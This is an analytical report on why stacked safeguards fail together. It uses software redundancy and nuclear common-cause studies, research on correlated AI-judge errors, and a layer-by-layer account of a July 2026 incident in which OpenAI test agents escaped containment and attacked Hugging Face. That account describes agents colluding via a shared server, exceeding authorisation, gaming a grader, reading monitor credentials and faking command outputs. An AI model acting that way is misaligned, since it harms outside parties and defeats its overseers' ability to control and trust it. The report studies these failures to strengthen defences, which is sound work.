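### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone draws on the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the developer to choose different methods on purpose, such as another programming language or another way of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two functions, the chance of a joint failure is

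$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do badly where the other does well. A negative covariance lowers the total, which the variance cannot do, so in theory two safeguards can fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of the attacks on an AI model are single harmful requests and half are harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps. A filter that reads one message at a time misses 2% of the single requests and 18% of the split tasks, or 10% overall. A monitor that reads an account's whole history misses 18% of the single requests and 2% of the split tasks, also 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each type of attack, 0.36% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were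 independent across all attacks. Under the same assumption, 1.64% would get past two separately built filters that both had the first filter's miss rates.

Adding a different method is not always better than adding a second filter, though. If the monitor missed 30% of the single requests and 20% of the split tasks, its pattern of misses would still be the opposite of the filter's, but the two together would miss 2.1%, and two filters would miss less. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about choosing methods for software, and add that developers seldom know their methods' strengths and weaknesses well enough to make the comparison.

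There is little evidence of negative correlation between failures. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment where researchers planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived. They think using different methods can realistically bring some benefit even when the correlation is positive, but that nobody can assume negative correlation in a real system without measuring it.

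Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used different software versions in several airliners. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other.

### How much redundancy still helped

In 1997, Les Hatton accepted that versions fail together, but argued from the measurements that three ordinary versions with a vote would still be more reliable than one excellent version that cost as much to write. He also thought the advantage would grow as the reliability target rose.

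*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used two experiments to check how much redundancy improves reliability. In the Knight and Leveson data, an average program version failed about 19 times as often as an average group of three versions with a vote. That is a large improvement, but it would have been about 640-fold if the versions had failed independently.

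Hatton's claim that better versions gain more has weaker support. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst versions from the data one by one, the gain fell from 19 to 7 and later rose as high as 92, though by then only a handful of joint failures remained. The other data came from the NASA project reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt et al., 1991). The researchers simulated broken sensors, which made the programs' task harder under some conditions than others.

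| Average failure rate of one version | How many times better a vote among three was |
|---|---|
| 0.004% | 2.1 |
| 0.007% | 4.3 |
| 0.008% | 4.9 |
| 0.047% | 3.4 |
| 0.64% | 64 |
| 2.9% | 12 |

Here the gain was smallest where the versions were most reliable, possibly because the easy mistakes had gone and the remaining failures were on inputs that were hard for everyone. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the gain could rise or fall and that predicting which would be very difficult.

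Programmers also disagree about whether several versions are worth the money. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha worked out in 2001 that putting all the effort into one version is almost always better. Sha was asking how to spend a fixed budget, as OscarD does when comparing a few strong layers with many weak ones. Language models have since made extra versions much cheaper, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are experimenting with them again. However, versions from one model may share its mistakes.

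Most AI safeguards don't use voting, and one working safeguard is often enough, so the useful figure is how often all of them fail. Readers can calculate this for any selection of Knight and Leveson's programs from their table of joint failures.

| Number of versions | Average chance that all fail, per million cases | Share of remaining failures that the last version also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 0.07% |
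| 2 | 13 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 8.3% |

The right-hand column gives the quantities $m_1, c_2, c_3$ and so on from the case for stacking. A second version misses 1.8% of the cases the first misses, about 26 times its usual failure rate. The third, fourth and fifth miss a larger share, but each catches more than 90% of the cases the others miss. This is the best experimental support for the view that imperfect layers are worth stacking even when their failures are clearly linked.

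It supports that view under more favorable conditions than those at an AI developer. The test cases were random, and nobody was searching for inputs that would make several programs fail at once. The specification had already been corrected in an earlier experiment. The programmers also didn't share a manager who could cut all their budgets.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers count how often parts fail together rather than asking why. The American engineer Karl Fleming proposed the beta factor in the mid-1970s as a simple way to use those counts.

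Suppose a plant has pairs of pumps, and its records contain 100 failed pumps. Ninety failed alone, and the other ten failed in five pairs, each pair from a single cause. The beta factor is 10/100, or 0.1. In general, if a part fails with probability $Q$, then $\beta Q$ is the chance that a shared cause takes out the part and all its partners, and $(1-\beta)Q$ is the chance that it fails on its own. The chance that all $n$ parts fail is approximately

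$$\beta Q + \big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^n.$$

Beta factors from nuclear records mostly range from a few percent to about 20%, depending on the type of part, and analysts without good data often start from 10%. Counted the same way, an average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs has a beta factor of about 2%.

With a beta factor of 0.1 and safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the formula gives the following results.

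| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

The chance of joint failure can't fall below 1%, however many safeguards the developer adds. The second safeguard reduces the risk a lot, the third a little, and the rest hardly at all. Halving the beta factor would halve the remaining risk, which no number of extra safeguards could do.

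Two safeguards that each fail once in 10 times, with a beta factor of 0.1, fail together only 1.8 times as often as independent ones, which many developers would accept. The same beta factor matters much more for reliable safeguards. If each failed once in 1,000 times, the pair would fail together about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million. As a developer improves its individual safeguards, shared causes will therefore account for a growing share of the remaining joint failures.

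The 1% limit comes from the formula's assumption that a shared cause always disables every safeguard. That is reasonable for two identical pumps with the same faulty seal, but doubtful for ten safeguards of different kinds, some of which would probably survive. Nuclear analysts have more detailed models that separately estimate how often a cause disables two parts, three parts or all of them. Knight and Leveson's data also don't fit a fixed limit, since the fifth program still caught most of the failures that got past the other four.

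An organizational cause could fit the beta-factor formula better than a difficult input does. A hard radar case defeats only some programs, whereas a decision to switch off all monitoring and filtering for a test removes both safeguards at once. The beta factor for a developer's safeguards therefore depends on which causes are present, so a value taken from pumps is only an illustration.

### Putting the organization into the calculation

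Analysts normally apply a beta factor to groups of similar parts, such as two pumps of the same make. They usually treat a pump and an alarm as independent because they share no parts, although the same maintenance department may look after both. At Bhopal the scrubber, the siren and the refrigeration were different types of equipment, so a beta factor for each would have missed the connections between them.

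Several researchers have tried to close this gap, including George Apostolakis, who worked on it a decade before he disputed Sagan's argument about guards. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis (1994) studied work processes at nuclear plants, such as how staff plan, carry out and check maintenance. They used ratings of the organization to adjust the probabilities in a plant's risk model, so that parts exposed to the same badly run process no longer counted as independent.

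Ali Mosleh and colleagues proposed a simpler correction called the omega factor. They split a part's failure rate into an inherent rate, $\lambda_I$, and an additional rate caused by the organization, which they expressed as a multiple of the first:

$$\lambda = \lambda_I (1 + \omega).$$

An omega of 2, for example, means that the organization triples the failure rate. Suppose omega is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, and it applies to three safeguards at once. On average, each safeguard fails twice as often as it would in a perfect organization. If the safeguards failed independently at that average rate, joint failures would be eight times as common as in a perfect organization. Because the safeguards get worse together, joint failures are actually 14 times as common, the average of 1 and 27.

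Mohaghegh and Mosleh (2009) went further and set out principles for connecting the technical risk model to a theory of how organizations work, including their management practices and safety culture. Such a model can trace how a decision about training or staffing affects equipment, which is much closer to what Leveson wants than a single multiplier.

All three approaches need numbers that are hard to get. An analyst has to rate something like the quality of a plant's planning, then estimate how much bad planning raises the failure rate of each part. Maintenance records may show that somebody left a valve closed but not why, so the analyst has to rely heavily on expert judgment. The analyst could also count the same cause twice. If a technician makes the same mistake on two pumps, that failure is already in the plant's beta factor, and adding an organizational factor on top would exaggerate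 the risk.

Leaving the organization out of the calculation is still a numerical choice, because it sets the organization's effect on dissimilar protections to zero. This counts against the objection Leveson would make, that a precise-looking number for safety culture is worse than no number.

### What the same data would look like for AI safeguards

Knight and Leveson could measure dependence because they ran every program on every test case. A developer's ordinary records only show how later safeguards handled the attacks that reached them. If a filter blocks a harmful request, the model never answers it, and nobody learns whether the model would have refused or the monitor would have noticed.

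The developer would have to send the same attacks through each safeguard separately, in a closed test environment. It would test the model's refusals with the filter off, then run the filter and the monitor on the same material without letting them stop anything. The result would be a table with a row for each attack and a column for each safeguard.

Suppose a developer tests 10,000 attacks, and the model's training fails to stop 2,000 of them, the filter 1,000 and the monitor 1,500. If these failures were independent, about 30 attacks would get past all three. If 240 did, the safeguards would be failing together eight times as often as expected, and the developer could examine those attacks to look for the reason. It could also calculate how much each safeguard adds to the others, which is more useful than its failure rate alone.

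The attacks would have to resemble the ones the system will face, including attacks by people who adapt to the safeguards. Somebody would also have to decide which attacks had succeeded. Knight and Leveson used a 28th program for this. An AI developer would probably use human reviewers or another model, and if these missed the same kinds of attack as the safeguards, the worst joint failures would be recorded in the table as successes for the safeguards.

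Littlewood and colleagues (2001) calculate that to be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 tests without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need 46,000. The operators of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England completed a test of that larger size on the software that shuts down the reactor. For still rarer failures, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. This would also apply to an AI developer claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

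Even a perfect table of this kind would measure the safeguards as they were in one week, under one set of managers. It would show the effect of attack difficulty but not of deadlines, because every attack would be tested against safeguards built on the same schedule. To measure the effect of the organization, a developer would have to repeat the test for every release and record whether the schedule had slipped, who had approved exceptions, and which specialists had worked on more than one safeguard. It could then check whether all the safeguards got worse in the same releases.

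One developer would need a long time to learn much from its own records. If the organization is in a bad state for 10% of releases, then 20 releases will include two bad ones on average, with a 12% chance of none. Nuclear analysts deal with the same shortage by pooling records from many plants. AI developers could pool theirs if they agreed on what counts as a failure and were willing to report the harmless ones.

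## Whether AI safety methods share blind spots

Even without pooled records, researchers can ask which conditions would defeat which safety methods. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques for making a model safe, and concluded that the cheap, widely used ones share nearly all their weaknesses. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in a conference volume in July 2026.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

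Three of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and weak-to-strong generalization. RLAIF replaces some or all of the human raters used in RLHF with an AI model that applies a written list of principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

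The other four are further from ordinary training. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. Representation engineering involves finding patterns in a model's internal activity that go with a concept such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, trains a new system on the combined result, and repeats the process. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, would be a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

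Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode of a technique if it gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven that could affect many techniques:

- **Safety tax:** developers can't or won't pay the cost of making a system safe, which is usually lost performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI abilities become extreme or advance suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
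- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate to defeat the check.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** checking a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalization:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

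"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tax | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capability jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
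| Collusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hard evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bad generalization | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In Dung and Mai's analysis, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have the same failure modes, and RLHF differs only in that it is not vulnerable to collusion, because people give the feedback. They attribute the overlap to a shared procedure. All three techniques adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and all three need a supervisor who can recognize a good answer.

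Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. The table implies the following for a developer that adds them to the three cheap techniques.

| Techniques used together | Failure modes that all of them share |
|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalization |
| The same three and debate | Capability jumps, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalization |
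| The same three and representation engineering | Early deception, bad generalization |
| All five | Bad generalization |

Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, and on how models generalize from safety training. They also find Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising. They doubt that companies afraid of falling behind would pay for these methods, but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

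### Where the text and the table disagree

Dung and Mai's text does not always match their table. They write that in iterated amplification, the AI systems working on different parts of a task may deceive people or collude, but the table marks the technique as safe from both. They also contradict the table by listing only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception. In the text, they call capability jumps a failure mode of Scientist AI, because a system without goals might still acquire them or manipulate people, but the table marks this as unclear.

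Both the table and the section on representation engineering describe bad generalization as a danger of the technique, since training might teach a model to deceive more effectively. The discussion at the end suggests otherwise, but this is probably a slip because, according to the same discussion, debate and representation engineering together prevent "almost all" failure modes, and bad generalization is the only one left. The preprint contains the same contradictions.

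The contradictions affect the recommendations but not the finding about the three techniques that need few resources. Dung and Mai favor Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four, twice as many as representation engineering, which also needs far fewer resources.

### What a shared failure mode does not show

Two techniques that share a failure mode, such as vulnerability to a sudden jump in capability, might still fail on different occasions, and the table can't show how often they would fail together. Techniques with different failure modes can also fail together if one event triggers both. For example, a jump in capability might make a model's work harder to check and also make the model better at deception.

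The entries are the judgments of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and expect to revise it. They knew of no leading model trained with debate, so the debate column describes a proposal. They left out evaluations, monitoring and the organization that runs them, but argue that evaluation and monitoring are promising additions because they differ so much from training.

The safety tax is the only organizational failure mode of the seven. Dung and Mai treat it as a property of each technique, but it can also act as a common cause. A developer that won't accept lower performance rejects both Scientist AI and iterated amplification, and perhaps debate as well. It keeps the three techniques that overlap most, plus representation engineering if it uses that at all. This single decision leaves the developer with fewer safeguards, and those that remain share more weaknesses.

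### Different models, the same mistakes

RLAIF and many evaluations and monitors depend on one AI model to judge another. If the two models make the same mistakes, the judge will approve answers it should reject.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

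When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' estimates for the first collection imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often when both are wrong. When they used one model to grade the others, it inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The inflation was often larger for models from its own company.

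Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

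$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to its judge, the higher its score (an average correlation of 0.84). Part of this correlation arose because better models are more similar to good judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% right against 41%.

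In weak-to-strong training, the student also improved more when its mistakes differed from its supervisor's, a pattern measured across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models had more overlap in their mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. But all the similarity measurements came from multiple-choice tests, and the study can't show that similarity caused the biased scores.

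Researchers have since tested newer models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by how one relates to the other, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once. To express the loss, Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ judges are worth when the average correlation between their errors is $\bar\rho$:

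$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of sentences that people also disagree about, although Kohli found a similar result on a more conventional test of judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to judges that picked the better of two answers. The judges, tested on 400 pairs of answers, included leading models released this year and open-weight models.

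| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models from Google | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All of the above (11 models) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their correlation was 0.60 and their accuracy only 71%. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones was just 0.07. Even so, a vote among the three leading models was more accurate than a vote among all 11 judges, 93% to 92%, because the weaker judges made more errors of their own.

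### What happens when safeguards are stacked

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often stacked safeguards fail together. Four AI judges and a program with 174 fixed rules for detecting dangerous patterns in text reviewed 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose on a computer. A safeguard ought to block 560 of those actions.

| Pair of safeguards | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
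|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule program and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second AI judge missed about half of the dangerous actions that got past the first, while the rule program missed about an eighth of them. By Yang's measure, a pair of AI judges was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending partly on whether sending an action to a human counted as catching it. The rule program and one judge together were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company.

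Improving one safeguard didn't always improve the safeguards as a whole. Yang added rules for cloud computing to the program and cut its miss rate by 20%, but these rules caught nothing that a group of three AI judges would have missed. The rules were also weak outside the areas their designers had covered, missing 53% of dangerous actions in one set of cases. Nobody in the experiment tried to evade the rules, but an attacker who knew them could.

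Yang's data can't establish that the rule program and the judges are fully independent, because most of the tests were too small to rule out a moderate connection even if the true connection was zero. It is also uncertain how much of the overlap between the AI judges comes from shared difficulty, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

### One model family in every layer

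A developer has good reasons to use its own model for feedback, evaluation and monitoring. The model is already available, the developer's engineers know how to use it, and they don't have to send unreleased work to a competitor. Separate teams can each reasonably make this choice without noticing that the others have too.

Suppose a new model starts out with 1,000 kinds of harmful answer, and the older model that grades it during RLAIF can detect 950 of them. If training works perfectly, it removes those 950 and leaves the other 50. If the same grader then scores the evaluation, it finds no harmful answers, because it can't detect the kinds that remain. A monitor with the same blind spots misses them too, so neither the evaluation nor the monitor adds protection against those 50 kinds of harm.

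If a different AI judge's misses overlapped with the grader's as much as the misses of Yang's two judges overlapped with each other, it would find about 25 of the 50. A check that overlapped as little as the rule program would find about 44. Yang's figures come from a different task, so these numbers only illustrate why a high miss rate in the grader is less of a problem than a monitor that misses the same things.

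Safeguards built on the same model family can also change together. During Yang's study, one company's service answered 50 of 112 batches of questions with a different version of the model from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. If a developer's grader, evaluator and monitor all call the same service, such a switch could change all three on the same day.

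Ghanem (2026) makes a similar argument in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about AI systems that write software, protect it and test it for flaws. Even organizations with separate managers and budgets can share blind spots if they license the same model. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured failures across all three roles.

Using the same model as the monitor may still help, because a copy may understand the model's reasoning best. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proves part of this claim by showing that the error from misreading how the model's reasoning leads to its answers disappears if the monitor is the same model. But the monitor could still fail to recognize the answer as harmful, or collude with the model.

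Switching to another company's model may not help much with ordinary mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Much of the overlap therefore seems to be industry-wide and would remain however well a developer was run. The more important organizational choice may be whether to use AI judges in every layer or to base some layers on fixed rules, human experts or limits on what the model can access.

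### An experiment on a developer's real layers

A developer could test the filter, the monitor and the model's refusals on the same attacks to measure how often they miss the same ones. To include training and evaluation in the test, the developer would need to start with flawed models instead of attacks. Dung and Mai cite a precedent in which Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, then found that three standard training methods together could fail to remove it.

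An outside group could train 200 copies of a developer's model, each with one known flaw, such as concealing mistakes from its users. The developer would put each copy through its normal safety training and evaluations. Whatever the results, it would then run every copy in a closed environment with the usual filter and monitor. The developer's staff wouldn't know which flaw each copy had. As in the test with attacks, the developer could compare the number of flaws that both the evaluators and the monitor missed with the number expected if the two missed flaws independently.

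Planting the flaws also lets the outside group detect errors that every AI grader on a panel shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement among graders can reveal one grader's mistake but not an error they all share. The outside group knows the right answer for every copy because it put the flaw there.

Flaws that outsiders invent may be easier to find than those that arise from the developer's own training. Ghanem's proposed measure could test this. It divides the share of the developer's own flaws that a checker misses by the share of independently planted flaws it misses. If a monitor missed 30% of the developer's own flaws and 12% of the planted ones, the ratio would be 2.5. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the monitor shared blind spots with the training process. The developer would need a list of its own flaws compiled without that monitor,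 perhaps from user reports or human investigators.

Yang's experience suggests that the developer should record which version of each model ran and decide beforehand how to count a case that a safeguard passes to a human. In Yang's study, counting these cases as catches instead of misses reversed five conclusions. A real test could follow each case to see whether the reviewer stopped it. The developer would also have to let testers attack the complete system, because Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that estimates based on testing safeguards one at a time overstated how well the whole stack would hold.

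To find out whether the model family is a common cause, the developer would run the experiment three times on the same flaws. In the first run, its own model would do the feedback, grading and monitoring. In the second, models from different companies would do these jobs. In the third, human experts and fixed rules would replace some of the AI judges. If joint misses fell sharply in the second run, the single model family would be a common cause. If they fell only in the third, using models from different companies would not be enough to reduce them.

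## OpenAI's July 2026 incident, layer by layer

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how one developer's safeguards can fail together. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and a research model that it never intended to release. Copies of these models, working as agents that could run commands by themselves, got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

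On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong in its systems. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations that OpenAI had invited to investigate, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

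### Six weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal OpenAI team notices this, and also sees an agent using a shared server as a message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents' activity overloads the shared server, which goes down |
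| July 5–6 | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the server. They take it offline and replace it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data |
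| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and staff begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

A week after the attack ended, while investigating something else, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Agent activity inside OpenAI's own network had triggered the July 19 alert, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

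Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. By then the attack had slowed, because many of the agents, including the ones coordinating it, had stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process ended them, but don't know which.

### Training and the evaluation

Training should have taught the research model to stay within its limits, but it sometimes rewarded the model for breaking them. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning agents wrote during one of the model's training runs. Attempts to probe restricted systems and serious cases of passing data through unapproved channels had both become more common as the run went on. OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist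 at long tasks and to work with other agents, and it thinks both abilities contributed to the incident.

Some training tasks were impossible by accident. On May 8, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not open. It tried to break into the shared server to get them.

The hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, had the same problem on a larger scale. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to turn that flaw into a working attack. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers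 can buy, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board.

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models' main aim was to find out how the automatic grader worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct answer to any task. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's grader had no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated answer. The evaluation could therefore also have overstated what the models could do.

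### Containment depended on one server

The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. Both kinds of isolation depended on a single server, which supplied the software packages the agents needed. Every agent could reach the server, and the server could reach the internet. Like the indicator lights on the Air Force's relief valves, this shared server could defeat two protections at once.

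Many runs also used the same login for this server, which let agents leave files there for others to read. On June 26 agents used this login and a flaw in the server software to gain administrator control. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on July 5 and 6. The message board returned on July 8 without it, while the agents could still all reach the same server. The shared login therefore helps explain the failures in May and June but not the one that led to Hugging Face.

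OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the environment and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the server software. This fairly explains the first escape. By July 7, OpenAI didn't know about the remaining flaws, but it knew that agents had taken over the server once. It restarted the evaluations with the same kind of server in the same position. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the first of the runs that Wijk and colleagues studied.

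A containment failure can also endanger other safeguards. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that was supposed to be watching them. OpenAI describes no interference with the tool, but the credentials brought the agents much closer to being able to interfere with it.

### The safeguards that OpenAI left out

When a customer uses one of OpenAI's models, several further safeguards apply. Filters block dangerous hacking requests, and standing instructions tell the model to stay within its task. For coding work, OpenAI also offers a system where a second model reviews risky actions before they run. None of these applied during the evaluation, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters and had not extended the other safeguards to this kind of test.

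The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations.

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because the evaluation was meant to test hacking ability. This is a good reason to remove filters, which would stop the model from trying to hack, but a much weaker reason to leave out monitors, which can alert a person without interfering with the task. OpenAI has since required reasoning monitors for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so monitoring is evidently compatible with this kind of testing.

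The missing safeguards included the monitor that OpenAI had added after its long-running model posted results on GitHub. OpenAI had fixed the weakness in that model's internal use, where it found the problem, but not in the hacking evaluation.

This resembles the mistake of a company whose safeguards all assume that danger begins at public release. OpenAI's version was narrower, because it did monitor its own employees' coding agents. It seems to have assumed that research runs needed less protection because they took place in a closed environment. If so, the other safeguards were missing when that environment failed.

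After the incident, OpenAI ran what it calls preliminary experiments to test how much the missing safeguards would have helped. With the software and standing instructions that customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The model that reviews actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the attack. It would have left about seven of the 700 agents that took part, and an agent with access to the message board could use what others had already discovered. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Some agents refused. One wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and that it would not take part.

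### Whether monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that using a leaked login to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then treated the goal as more important.

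But the claim is about OpenAI's current system. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the current system benefited from that work, the incident is a poor test of how well it would detect something new.

Paging the security team also does not stop anything by itself. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack, and responders traced it to the right evaluation, but the evaluation continued. Earlier detection would have helped only if the people on call had decided differently.

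The records that monitors read can also become less reliable once containment fails. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had learned to fake the results of commands, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained such fakes. All the cases they found were small tests, and the steps needed to set up the fakes remained visible. OpenAI writes, in a passage that seems to concern training, that none of the tampering it observed altered the logs its monitors see.

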